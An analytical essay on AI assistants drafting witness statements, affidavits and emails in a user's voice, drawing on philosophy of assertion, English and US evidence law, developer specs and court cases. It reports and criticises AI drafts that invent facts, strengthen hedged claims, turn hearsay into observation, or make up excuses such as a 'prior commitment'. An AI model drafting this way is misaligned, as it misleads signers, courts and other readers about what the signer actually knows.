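# When an AI writes in someone else's voice: whose knowledge is being asserted

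## Who is speaking when someone else drafts the words

People have long put their names to words that someone else wrote. Lawyers draft affidavits (written statements that a witness swears are true) for their clients, and speechwriters draft speeches for politicians. AI assistants now do the same work for anyone who asks. A person types in some notes, asks for a witness statement or an email, and gets back a finished text in the first person, which they then sign, swear to or send.

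The *signer* is the person in whose name the text goes out and who answers for its truth. The *drafter* is the person or system that composes the words, and the *source account* is whatever information or material the signer gave the drafter beforehand. Most problems with a draft are matters of tone or length. The serious problem is a draft that contains claims beyond the source account, because a reader who sees only the signed text will assume the signer knows them to be true.

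### One collision, four changes

Suppose a witness to a road accident gives an assistant these notes:

> I heard a bang and looked up. A blue car was in the junction. I think its light was red. My neighbour said it had been speeding.

The assistant returns a sentence for signature:

> I saw the blue car speed through a red light and hit a cyclist.

It reads well, and every part of it might be true. The witness still cannot vouch for it.

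The cyclist is invented. No cyclist appears in the notes, and a bang and a car in a junction could equally mean the car hit a lamp post. A statement with no basis in the source account is an *unsupported claim*.

The red light does come from the notes, but in them the witness only thought it was red. By dropping "I think", the assistant *raised the certainty*, making the signer sound surer than they were. A text's *expressed certainty* is how sure it makes its signer sound.

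The draft also uses "I saw" for something the witness did not see. They heard a bang, looked up, and found a car already in the junction. They did not see it enter or hit anything, so the claim that it ran the light is an inference from where it was when they looked. The draft has changed the *basis of knowledge*, which is how the signer is supposed to know something, whether by seeing it, hearing it, being told it or working it out.

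Finally, the claim that the car was speeding came from the neighbour. The draft has *changed the speaker* by leaving out the neighbour and presenting the accusation as the witness's own. Keeping track of which person or system said what is called *speaker attribution*. Losing it can do harm even when the neighbour was right, because if the neighbour also gives a statement, a court will count two witnesses to the car's speed when there was only one.

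Some of these changes are easier to catch than others. A check only for topics missing from the notes would flag the cyclist but miss the other changes, because the notes do mention a red light and speeding. The changes also tend to occur together. When the sentence no longer mentions the neighbour, "I saw" also covers the speeding, so hearsay is presented as the speaker's own observation.

### Asserting and knowing

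The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have separated the content of a claim from the act of putting it forward as true. For example, someone who says that if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street has not asserted that it is raining. Similarly, a draft on a screen has content, but nobody has yet put that content forward as true. The signer does so by *adoption*, which means taking the drafted text as their own statement.

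In *Knowing and asserting*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996) proposed that assertion has a single rule, that one must assert something only if one knows it. He started by supposing that assertion has rules, as a game does, and looked at what this would explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, he compared a person who asserts something without knowing it to one who gives an order without the authority to give it.

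Much of the evidence for the rule comes from how people talk. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together. Listeners feel free to ask "How do you know?", and a speaker cannot dismiss the question by replying that they never claimed to know. When challenged, speakers often fall back on "I think so", which listeners understand as a weaker claim. The witness in the example had already chosen the weaker claim before anyone asked, but the draft replaced it with the stronger one.

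Lotteries also suggest that high probability is not enough to justify an assertion. Before the result is out, it seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket did not win", however many tickets there are. A drafter that fills a gap in someone's notes with the likeliest detail is making the same kind of claim on the signer's behalf. Even if it guesses well from what usually happens at junctions, it is still guessing about what happened at the one in the notes.

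Many philosophers think the rule is too strict. In one standard objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person reads the time off a café clock that stopped days ago and happens to be right. They do not know the time, yet it seems proper for them to tell it. In another, a cat owner tells a friend that there is a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. Some philosophers therefore require only that the claim be true, and others only that the speaker have good reason for it. Under the second requirement, the speaker need not even believe the claim. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a teacher who is a convinced creationist but tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey considers the teacher's statement proper.

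The choice of rule makes some difference to what the witness to the collision can properly assert. If only truth mattered, the statement could mention the cyclist as long as there had been one, which is hard to accept when the witness saw none. If the rule requires knowledge or good reason, the cyclist has to be removed. The claim about speeding is less clear. People know many things only because someone told them, so if the neighbour was reliable and well placed, the witness might be entitled to assert that the car was speeding, but never that they *saw* it speeding. A witness statement also needs to give the source of what the witness knows, which none of these rules requires.

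Keith DeRose, who defends the knowledge rule, responds to the clock and cat cases by arguing that a speaker who reasonably thought they were following the rule may deserve no blame, even if the assertion was improper. Several philosophers reject this distinction between blame and impropriety as an evasion, but it does fit a signer who reads "hit a cyclist", supposes the assistant found it in some official record, and signs in good faith.

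### Three roles in one speaker

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, argued that the word "speaker" covers three roles that different people can fill. The *animator* physically produces the utterance. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In casual talk, one person usually fills all three roles. But someone who reads a deposition aloud in court is only the animator of words that someone else wrote and is committed to. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives an example from government with a different person in each role, where a press secretary speaks lines that a speechwriter wrote and the head of state answers for them.

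In AI drafting, the assistant is the author, at least of the wording, and the signer is the principal. The signer is usually also the animator, because they send the email or read the statement aloud, though a lawyer or clerk may read it instead. The assistant cannot be the principal, because Goffman describes the principal as a person active in some social capacity, and the only such person behind the assistant's "I" is the signer.

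His definition of the author has two parts, sentiments and words, and these can come from different sources when someone else drafts the text. If the assistant had only tidied the witness's grammar, the witness would have supplied the sentiments and the assistant the words. With the cyclist, the assistant supplied both. A signer may be happy to let someone else choose the words without meaning to let them choose the claims, and a reader can't tell from the finished text whether the drafter chose only the words or the claims too.

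Goffman also pointed out that the "I" in a statement is a figure, a character the speaker presents, and that phrases such as "I think" put some distance between that figure and what it says. Reporting what somebody else said places a second speaker inside the first one's statement. The witness's notes contain both devices, "I think" and "my neighbour said". The draft removes both, leaving a single "I" who vouches for everything.

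### What a signature adds in law

In England and Wales, a witness statement stands in for what the witness would say aloud in court. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* requires it to include a *statement of truth*, and its *Practice Direction 22* prescribes the wording, which begins "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true". By signing, the witness also acknowledges that anyone who makes a false statement, or "causes to be made" such a statement, without an honest belief in its truth may face proceedings for contempt of court. The phrase "causes to be made" is broad enough to cover a person who had someone else do the writing.

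American federal law relies on the crime of perjury. Under the United States Code's *Perjury generally* section, a person commits it by wilfully swearing or subscribing to "any material matter which he does not believe to be true", and can go to prison for up to five years. Nobody has to administer an oath, because the Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* section generally gives a signed and dated declaration the same force as an affidavit if it includes a short statement that it is made under penalty of perjury. A witness can therefore have a chatbot draft a declaration and sign it as evidence without speaking to another person.

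Both penalties depend on what the signer believed. American courts generally follow *United States v. Dunnigan*, which requires that false testimony be given wilfully, "rather than as a result of confusion, mistake, or faulty memory" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law*, 2010). A witness who skims past the cyclist and signs has made a mistake, and one who reads the draft, pictures the scene and comes to believe in the cyclist has an honest belief. Neither fits this definition of perjury, though a court may now have false evidence before it. Lackey's teacher, by contrast, could be right about the evidence and still be in trouble under oath, because she did not believe what she said.

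Separately, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 602* allows a witness to testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that they have *personal knowledge* of it. According to the commentary on Hawaii's version of the rule, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, this means that the witness perceived the event and now remembers perceiving it. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 56* also requires personal knowledge for affidavits supporting or opposing summary judgment, in which a judge decides all or part of a case without a trial. These affidavits must also set out facts that would be admissible in evidence.

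By this standard the witness's rough notes were better evidence than the polished draft. Hearing a bang is first-hand knowledge, since the requirement covers all the senses. "I think its light was red" is admissible too. According to a commentary on the legal database vLex, such phrases affect only how much weight the evidence deserves. Deleting "I think" therefore did nothing for the statement's admissibility, and it removed information the court needed to judge its weight. As for the neighbour, the advisory committee's note to Rule 602 covers almost this case. A witness who heard someone make a statement has personal knowledge that the person made it, and may testify to that if the separate rules on hearsay allow, but not to the matter the statement was about.

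In *Antonio v. Barnes*, an appeals court reversed a summary judgment because the supporting affidavits did not affirmatively show personal knowledge of specific facts. Swearing to a fact on "information or belief" is not enough either, according to LexisNexis' *Submitting Evidence in Support of a Motion for Summary Judgment*. The English rules are more permissive. Under Practice Direction 32, a statement may include matters of information or belief, but it must mark them as such and give their source. An English witness could write that the neighbour had told them the car was speeding and that they believed it. The assistant's version would break the rule even if the car had been speeding.

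The American requirement has a weak point, though, because Rule 602 allows the witness's own testimony to prove personal knowledge. A drafter who writes "I saw" therefore supplies the foundation along with the claim. Readers can't detect this problem from the text, so somebody has to ask the witness where they were looking.

### From email to affidavit

It would be odd to hold an assistant's note about a lunch booking to the standard of sworn evidence. Many philosophers think the standard for assertion depends on the setting. A host's fair recollection is enough to tell a friend who mildly dislikes cheese that there is none in the curry, but not enough to tell a friend with a deadly allergy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes John Turri's alternative, which keeps one standard for assertion but requires less credibility for conjecturing and more for guaranteeing.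 On either account, someone signing an affidavit must meet a higher standard than someone sending an email.

The documents differ in what hangs on them, in what the reader takes for granted, and in whether the reader can question the signer.

| Document | What hangs on it | What the reader assumes | Can the reader question the signer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | Usually little, and a second email can correct it | The sender means it, whoever typed it | Yes, by replying |
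| Personal statement for a university or a job | A place or a post | The story is true, and often that the writing shows the applicant's own ability | Only if there is an interview |
| Police report | A charge, sometimes a conviction | The officer is recording what they saw and did | Often only later, if the case comes to trial |
| Witness statement for a trial | The outcome of the case, and contempt if the witness lied | The witness would say the same aloud | Usually, in cross-examination |
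| Affidavit for an urgent or paper-only decision | A frozen bank account or a lost case, and prosecution if the signer lied | The signer has marked off what they know from what others told them | Often not before the judge decides |

Higher stakes do not guarantee that anyone can question the person making a statement. English courts require an affidavit from anyone who applies for a search order or a freezing injunction, and judges often decide such applications before the other side has heard of them. The other side cannot ask "How do you know?", so the affidavit has to include the answer, often in small phrases such as "I think" and "my neighbour said". An assistant can remove such phrases from emails too. If it turns "I think the invoice went out on Friday" into "The invoice went out on Friday", it has made the same change as in the red light example, and the damage depends on what the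 recipient does next.

There are three views on how such drafting should work. The first is that signing makes the words the signer's own, whoever wrote them. The second is that testimony must be in the witness's own words. The third is that an AI may draft as long as it works from a preserved record that others can use to check each claim. The choice between them depends a good deal on questions of fact: whether assistants add or strengthen claims, whether they keep track of who said what, whether signers notice, and whether reading a draft changes what a signer remembers or believes.

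## The view that signing makes the words the signer's own

On the first view of AI drafting, a person who signs a text adopts its words and so asserts them, whoever or whatever composed them. The same holds for a politician who delivers a speechwriter's words. If the politician breaks a promise made in the speech, we blame the politician rather than the speechwriter, because the politician accepted the words and delivered them.

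There is a strong practical case for this view. It gives the reader one person to question and, if the text is false, one person to hold responsible. If responsibility followed authorship, a signer who had signed something false could blame the drafter, who could blame the signer's notes. A judge would have to work out who composed each sentence before asking whether it was true. The view also helps people who write badly or in a second language. Lawyers have long drafted for paying clients, and an assistant can do some of that work for people who can't afford a lawyer.

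### Speaking through somebody else

In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig examines how a person or group can assert something through a spokesperson. If a company's press officer announces that a factory will close, the company has asserted it, even though none of its directors spoke. Ludwig explains this by the press officer's role. The people involved treat words spoken in that role as committing the company, much as an individual's own words commit the individual.

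A drafted email is usually an easier case than the press officer's statement, because the draft binds nobody until the user sends it, and the user can read it before deciding. The press officer's words bind the company as soon as she speaks them, because the company gave her the role beforehand.

An AI agent with permission to answer emails by itself is much closer to a press officer. The account holder may be committed to sentences they have never seen, and the argument for holding them to those sentences must rest on the permission they gave. That permission has limits. Someone who lets an agent arrange their meetings has not obviously agreed to let it make up excuses for them.

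This view has a different limit in cases of testimony. A company can send a press officer to state its position, but a witness can't send someone else to swear to what the witness saw. Proxy assertion explains how signers become committed to words they did not write, but it doesn't show that they were in a position to make that commitment. For a witness, that depends on what they saw and heard.

### Whether the assistant asserts anything

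If the assistant were asserting the claims in a draft, the signed text would have two speakers, and either might be to blame for its errors. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that current systems do not assert. On their account, an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it when it gets things wrong. The second requirement comes from their view of assertion as a social practice in which a speaker who breaks the norms has something to lose.

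A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs function to continue a text, whether or not the continuation is true. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that such a model still fails the second requirement. They add that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions on their behalf.

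This fits the first view well, because the signer is the one who can be sanctioned. A court can jail a witness for perjury, and a friend can stop trusting someone who makes excuses, but neither can do anything comparable to a chatbot.

The view does not depend on this argument, though. Suppose a future system could assert things in its own right. If it told a user that the trains were on strike, and the user then wrote the same thing to a colleague, each would have made an assertion, and the user would still be responsible for theirs.

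### What the developers ask of their models

AI companies have had to decide whether a false sentence in a draft counts as a lie by the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training.

Claude's standard for its own statements is stricter than most people's, ruling out even white lies such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. But Askell and colleagues apply this standard only to *sincere assertions*, defined as genuine first-person claims that something is true. They exempt *performative assertions*, which "both speakers know" are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Claude therefore isn't lying if it writes things it doesn't believe when a user asks for a persuasive essay or a list of counterarguments.

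They also say that these rules cover only Claude's own honesty. Claude's harm-avoidance principles and broader values determine whether it should help somebody else with a task that involves deception. Claude weighs factors such as how severe the harm would be, whether Claude would directly cause it, and whether the people affected had consented. Anthropic does not want Claude to produce deceptive "artifacts", which include essays and summaries. A dishonest affidavit could therefore still be off limits because of the harm it might do, even if Claude would not be lying by writing it.

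In the harm-avoidance section, Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does unprompted than for things a user asked for. This distinction matters a good deal for drafting. Askell and colleagues consider a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. The cyclist in the collision statement is like the first adviser's investment, because the witness asked for a statement but nobody asked Claude to add a cyclist to it.

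OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A witness statement depends instead on what the witness knows.

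OpenAI's current version does discuss a text that the user will send, an angry email they might regret on reflection (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model can raise this possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. This fits the first view, because it leaves the user to decide whether to adopt the text. But the passage is about whether to send the email, and doesn't address claims the model may have added to it.

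An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 27 October 2025, addressed third parties directly. By default, the assistant should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information. A user or developer could override this rule explicitly but not implicitly. None of the examples under the rule is a text that a user will sign or send as their own. The closest is a request for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, which OpenAI allowed because the user has no reasonable expectation that they are true. That explanation considers only the user's expectations, although a reader who saw the figures without the satire might expect them to be true.

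Elsewhere, the October 2025 version gave an example of drafting in the user's voice. A user asks for help with a Valentine's card to her husband, and OpenAI wanted the assistant to ask about special memories before writing. The bad response is a finished card about the laughter, joy and challenges the couple have shared. OpenAI faulted it for being generic, but could equally have objected that the assistant knew nothing about the marriage.

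Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### The reader outside the conversation

Anthropic's test for a performative assertion depends on what "both speakers" know. When a user asks Claude for an affidavit, the speakers are the user and Claude, who both know that the "I" in the text is not Claude. The affidavit passes the test, so Claude has not lied, whatever the text contains.

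The judge who reads the affidavit is a third party, and judges take affidavits as sincere because affidavits are meant to be sincere assertions. A persuasive essay can still work if every reader knows it is an exercise, but an affidavit would be useless if everyone took it that way. Claude's sentence is performative when Claude writes it and becomes sincere when the user signs it, although the words stay the same. Claude therefore doesn't lie by drafting an affidavit, but it does write the affidavit to serve as someone's sincere assertion.

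The rest of Anthropic's honesty section doesn't cover the judge either. Claude should basically never deceive anyone "it's interacting with", and should not try to create false impressions "in the user's mind". A defender of the first view can accept this. The signer is the one speaking to the judge, so the signer's honesty and the penalties for lying ought to protect the judge.

The signer needs some protection too, and here the exemption is weaker than it looks because it depends on the user knowing which parts of the draft are only wording. A witness who sees "hit a cyclist" may suppose that the assistant found the cyclist in a news report. The assistant then treats the sentence as performative, while the witness takes it as information that the assistant appears to be vouching for.

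The message accompanying a draft can also be a sincere assertion. If the assistant introduces the statement with "Here is your account, based on your notes", it is making a claim about the draft, and that claim is false because the statement includes a cyclist the notes don't mention. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to that claim even if they don't apply to the statement itself. An honest message would tell the user that the cyclist wasn't in the notes, but it would be simpler to leave the cyclist out of the statement.

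Anthropic's guidance on being helpful supports the same conclusion. According to Askell and colleagues, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed substantively. Similarly, a witness who asks for a tidy statement probably doesn't want new events added to it.

### "I have a prior commitment"

Suppose someone forwards a dinner invitation to an assistant and types "decline politely". The assistant writes:

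> Thank you so much for the invitation. Unfortunately I have a prior commitment that evening, but I hope you all have a lovely time.

A lie usually requires a speaker who believes that what they say is false. The user is the speaker because they send the text, so whether anyone has lied depends on what the user believes.

If the user does have something on that evening, nobody has lied. The assistant was guessing, but the user knows their own diary and adopts the claim by sending the email. The first view is strongest in this case, because the user's adoption gives the claim a basis it lacked when the assistant wrote it.

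A user who is free, notices the excuse and sends it anyway has lied. The lie is small, and many people would have told it without help.

A difficult case is a user who is free, skims a draft that declines a dinner invitation by saying they are busy, and sends it. The host now believes something false, but nobody lied, because the sender didn't think about the excuse and the assistant didn't know whether the sender was free. On the view that signing makes the words the signer's own, the sender is still responsible, as is anyone who sends things without reading them carefully. That seems fair for a dinner invitation. It is less satisfactory for an affidavit, because the court's problem is the false evidence, and blaming the signer afterwards doesn't remove it.

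Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules treat the excuse differently. Anthropic's honesty rules bar Claude from telling white lies of its own but don't cover a white lie in a draft, and a false excuse about dinner would hardly count as a harm. OpenAI's 2025 rule says the assistant should not mislead third parties without an explicit instruction to do so, and "politely" isn't an explicit instruction to invent an engagement. But the rule applies to "intentionally untrue" statements, and it isn't clear that a guess counts as one.

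The assistant could have avoided the problem by writing "Thank you for inviting me, but I'm going to say no this time". Declining politely does not require a reason. If the user wants to give one, the assistant can ask what it is.

### Help for people without a lawyer

The first view is most attractive where the alternative to an AI draft is a bad statement or none at all. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) gives an example from Washington State, where people can apply for a court order against domestic violence through an online questionnaire. The questionnaire is part of LawHelp Interactive, a free American service that has produced over a million sets of legal documents in each of the last several years. Halfway through, applicants reach an empty box that calls for a long account of what happened. The service is good at filling in forms but gives applicants little help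 with writing this account.

Lauritsen and Westermann suggest a button, beside the box, that opens a text or voice chat. The chat would switch to the applicant's language if necessary and draw on the answers already given in the questionnaire. It would ask questions based on a model of what a good statement contains, turn the answers into a draft and ask the applicant, "Does this seem accurate and complete?" If the applicant changed anything, the chat would check the new text against the model again. In one variation, a legal aid lawyer would then review the statement with the applicant. One of the two built a quick prototype, but they present the idea as a thought experiment and did not test it on applicants.

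They are willing to let the chat ask *leading questions*, which suggest their own answer. "What happened next?" is open, while "Did he stop you leaving?" is leading. Leading questions can be useful because someone who has never dealt with a court may leave out a blocked door, not realising that it matters. The question does not give them knowledge they lacked, because they were there and know whether he blocked the door.

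But leading questions also make it harder to tell where a claim came from. If a tired applicant answers "yes, I think so", the blocked door enters the source account, and anyone checking the draft against the chat will find support for it, even though the point came from the question and the applicant only agreed. Lauritsen and Westermann want designers to limit "excessive suggestiveness", expect critics to accuse such a system of coaching the witness, and think the court and the other side should know that AI help was available.

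Lauritsen and Westermann did test a related process on simpler documents: a tenant's complaint, a contract of sale and an employment contract. They wrote five flawed texts of each kind. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, asked questions about what was missing and then rewrote the texts using their answers. They found no invented facts in the 15 results, but they counted only entirely new facts as inventions and allowed details that followed from a given one. When a tenant's text said a leak had ruined their computer, the model called the computer "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and added that its loss had caused financial loss and significant inconvenience. Lauritsen and Westermann did not count this as an invention, though they accepted it could be called an embellishment. In a sworn statement it would be an unsupported claim, because the tenant never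 said what the computer was for.

The argument from access to justice has a further weakness. Lauritsen and Westermann expect that some applicants will read poorly and know little about courts. These people gain most from a draft but are also likely to find it hardest to check. On the first view, they are fully responsible for whatever the chat has added, and may have to defend it under questioning from the abuser's lawyer. The lawyer's review would help, but the service exists because free legal help is scarce.

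### Claims the signer learned from the draft

Adoption works well for the dinner invitation because the sender can check the claim against what they already know. The tenant can do the same, since people know whether they use their computer for work. The witness to the collision can't check the claim about the cyclist this way. They did not see one, and if they now believe there was one, they got the belief from the draft. By signing, they vouch for something they do not know. The main objection to the first view is that signing can make someone responsible for a claim without giving them the experience the claim is supposed to report.

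A defender might answer that people can properly pass on things they don't know themselves. The best example is Lackey's creationist teacher, who doesn't believe what she teaches about evolution and so, on most accounts, doesn't know it. Lackey argues that her pupils can still come to know it from her. If the teacher may pass on knowledge she lacks, perhaps someone who signs a well-founded draft may too.

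Pupils can rely on the teacher's statement because the evidence for it comes from biologists and their fossils, and a pupil who doubts her can look the matter up. Nobody in the class thinks she watched it happen. A court, by contrast, listens to an eyewitness because the witness was there. If the witness is only repeating the draft, the claim may have no evidence to support it. Even if the assistant took the detail about the cyclist from an accurate police record, the record is the evidence, and the court should see it instead of hearing its contents from someone who seems to confirm them independently.

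The defender's better reply is that the signer can delete the claim. A witness who remembers no cyclist can cut "hit a cyclist" from the draft before signing it. Once a careful signer has removed everything they can't vouch for, what remains is as much their own as if they had written it.

This reply works only if the signer notices what the draft has changed. A witness is fairly likely to notice an invented cyclist, but one who remembers thinking that the light was red may read "the light was red" and not notice that "I think" is missing. Asking "Does this seem accurate and complete?" invites the witness to approve the whole text with a single yes. "How do you know the light was red?" would be harder to answer without thinking. If signers reliably catch such changes, the first view can answer most of the objection. If they don't, they will swear to things they never knew, and the court won't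 be able to tell from their signatures.

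## The view that testimony must be in the witness's own words

English civil courts have an *own-words rule*, so they do not rely only on the signer to catch a drafter's changes. Practice Direction 32, which covers civil cases generally in England and Wales, requires a witness's statement to be in the witness's own words "if practicable". On this view, the assistant should never have drafted the collision witness's statement, and the witness should not have to search it for an invented cyclist.

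The rule gives written statements a protection that spoken evidence already had. When a witness gives evidence aloud, the lawyer who called them generally can't ask leading questions such as "You saw the blue car go through a red light, didn't you?", because the witness would only be agreeing to the lawyer's sentence. A written statement usually replaces this questioning. If the lawyer could write the same sentence for the witness to sign, the ban on leading questions would achieve very little.

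A witness's wording is itself evidence, as the collision witness's "I think" was. A drafter's smoother sentence may only show what the drafter thought would sound convincing.

### "Chris then jumped over"

In November 1952 Christopher Craig, aged 16, shot and killed a police officer on the roof of a warehouse in Croydon. The police had already caught his companion, Derek Bentley, aged 19, when Craig fired the fatal shot, but a jury convicted both of murder. Craig was too young to hang. Bentley was hanged in January 1953. Part of the evidence was a statement Bentley had made at the police station. He could barely read or write, so officers wrote it down for him. They told the court that he had dictated it without any questions from them, but Bentley said that they had asked him questions.

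The linguist Malcolm Coulthard analysed Bentley's statement decades later and noticed that it used the word "then" once every fifty-odd words, as in "Chris then jumped over and I followed". In a small set of statements by ordinary witnesses, Coulthard found the word once in 930 words, but in police officers' statements he found it about once every 78. Bentley's statement, like the officers' own, also often had "I then", whereas people telling a story usually say "then I".

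Coulthard also examined the denials in Bentley's statement, such as his claim that he did not know Craig had a gun until Craig fired it. People rarely mention things that did not happen unless someone asks about them. Coulthard concluded that the statement came partly from answers to questions and that police officers had supplied some of its wording.

The samples of witness and police statements were small, and a sentence could be true even if a policeman supplied the word "then". But the jury had heard that these were Bentley's unprompted words, and an answer to a question means something different from a volunteered remark. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1998, mainly because the trial judge's summing-up had been unfair.

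### How preparing a statement can affect memory

Bentley disputed how the police had taken his statement, but a witness whose memory has changed might not dispute anything. This worried the judge George Leggatt in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a commercial case about investment losses.

Leggatt described how witnesses usually prepare for a civil trial. Long after the events, a lawyer who knows which facts matter to the case drafts a statement for the witness. The witness refreshes their memory by reading documents, including some they never saw at the time, and the statement goes through several drafts. Months later, the witness rereads all this material before going to court. Leggatt thought this process fixes the statement's contents in the witness's mind, whether true or false, so that the witness remembers less and less from the original experience. He advised judges in commercial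 cases to place "little if any reliance" on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations (quoted in Mills & Reeve's *The fallibility of human memory and the contemporaneous document "top trump"*, 2025).

If he was right, the first view's main safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a signer who checks a draft against their memory may be using a memory the draft has already altered. Experiments on memory would have to establish how far this happens, but the courts acted before the question was settled. A working group on witness evidence reported in late 2019, and its proposals led to a new practice direction that came into force on 6 April 2021. According to Allen & Overy's *Reforms to witness statements* (2021), Leggatt's comments form its foundations.

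### Practice Direction 57AC

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction 57AC (Witness Evidence at Trial)* (2022) applies to trial witness statements, but not affidavits, in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial, property and similar disputes. Its appendix describes memory as "a fluid and malleable state of perception", which various influences can alter without the person knowing. Anyone preparing a statement should therefore avoid, as far as possible, practices that might change what the witness recalls.

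Lawyers should explain to the witness what a statement is for, if possible before collecting any evidence. They should then interview the witness before drafting the statement, using open questions as much as they can, and keep a full record. On important disputed matters they should not ask leading questions. These include any question that "puts words into the mouth, or information into the mind, of a witness". Asking the witness to the collision "Where was the cyclist?" would be leading, even though it sounds like a request for detail.

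The lawyer may then write the statement, even though the rule calls for the witness's own words, but should take its content only from the interview record. If something is missing, the lawyer should ask the witness another open question, and should not fill the gap by "proposing content for approval, amendment or rejection by the witness".

That last restriction rules out the usual way of working with an AI assistant, which is to ask for a complete draft and correct whatever looks wrong. It would also rule out the chat that Lauritsen and Westermann imagined for applicants in Washington State, at least if it writes the account and then asks whether it seems accurate and complete. More rounds of redrafting don't solve the problem. A chatbot can produce ten versions in an afternoon, but the appendix recommends as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly returning to a draft "may corrupt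 rather than improve recollection".

On important disputed points, the witness should also state how well they remember. The witness to the collision would have to write something like "I only saw the light for a moment" where the assistant had deleted "I think". The witness then signs a confirmation that the statement contains "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words", and the lawyer signs a certificate that the statement complies with the rules. If the statement doesn't comply, the court can strike out all or part of it, order a new draft, impose costs or make the witness give the evidence aloud.

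### A "digital assistant" in the High Court

In the High Court case *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), two brothers disagreed over whether to cremate their father in England, as William wanted, or bury him in France, as Jason wanted. Neither had a lawyer, but a district judge had ordered them to follow Practice Direction 57AC. Jason and his former wife Lucie disclosed in their statements that they had used a "digital assistant", meaning ChatGPT, for limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. Both claimed that they had written their own first drafts and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

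Judge Klein approached the evidence of both witnesses cautiously because he could not be sure that their statements were in their own words. He did not find that ChatGPT had invented anything, but he could not see why either witness had needed it, since both seemed sophisticated and their word processors could check spelling. He also thought that people don't usually call an AI tool a "digital assistant" when they speak. He could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase, or that Jason had chosen it to obscure what he had used, and nobody had given him the first drafts.

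One phrase is weak evidence of who wrote a document. Coulthard compared the use of "then" in Bentley's statement with other people's statements, whereas Judge Klein relied on how the phrase sounded to him. But Klein was deciding only whether he could trust the statements, and the missing drafts were a better reason for doubt than the phrase. The ChatGPT point did not decide the case either. Recordings of family conversations had already given him reasons to be wary of both brothers. Nothing corroborated Jason and Lucie's evidence that the father had repeatedly asked for a burial in France, so Klein rejected it, and he ordered a burial in England.

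The same judgment also deals with ghostwriting that involved no AI. A month before he died, the father signed a letter to a French court arguing that it had no jurisdiction over him. William said that his father had dictated it. Judge Klein was sure that William had composed it alone, and gave it no weight. The letter was complex and sounded like William's own documents in the case, while transcripts showed that the father was confused and struggled to express himself. The judge could compare the letter with those transcripts, but he had nothing to compare the ChatGPT statements with.

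Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), written for Australian lawyers, recommends keeping the first draft if a chatbot tidies a witness's account, so the lawyer can show that the tidying added nothing false.

### Rehearsing the answers

The case in Proctor's headline is the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), in which the complainant in a rape trial, the only prosecution witness, used AI to prepare for questioning rather than to write a statement. During cross-examination, they produced screenshots from their cloud storage to show where they had been that night, and the judge ordered a full download of their phone. The download contained a summary of their account, followed by 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The text included a promise to show them "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant explained that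 they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court.

The trial judge ruled that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and stopped the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a new trial. It agreed that witnesses must not be coached in any way, and quoted an earlier judgment's warning that even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of their evidence to fit a version that seems better remembered. But the complainant's main evidence was a police interview, recorded soon after they first complained and apparently years before they used the AI. The interview was uncontaminated, and a jury could assess the later answers with the AI documents in front of it.

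The court also saw an advantage in the coach being a machine. Coaching usually happens in private, and nobody can find out afterwards what the coach suggested, but here everything the AI had provided was in writing. However, the court did not know what the complainant had typed to get those answers. Asking for possible questions would look rather different from asking how to explain away an inconsistency.

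The court said that everyone involved in criminal trials should firmly discourage witnesses from using AI to prepare their evidence. It warned that judges might have to exclude evidence in an extreme case, and that complainants in sexual cases might expose more of their private lives to investigation.

### Rules on AI in witness statements

The Supreme Court of New South Wales adopted one of the strictest rules. Its practice note on generative AI, in force since February 2025, bars using the technology to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. Anyone filing an affidavit or witness statement must state in it that AI did not generate its content. A character reference contains few facts that a court could check, and a chatbot could write a warm one about anybody, so a reference is valuable almost entirely because someone who knows the person chose to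 write it.

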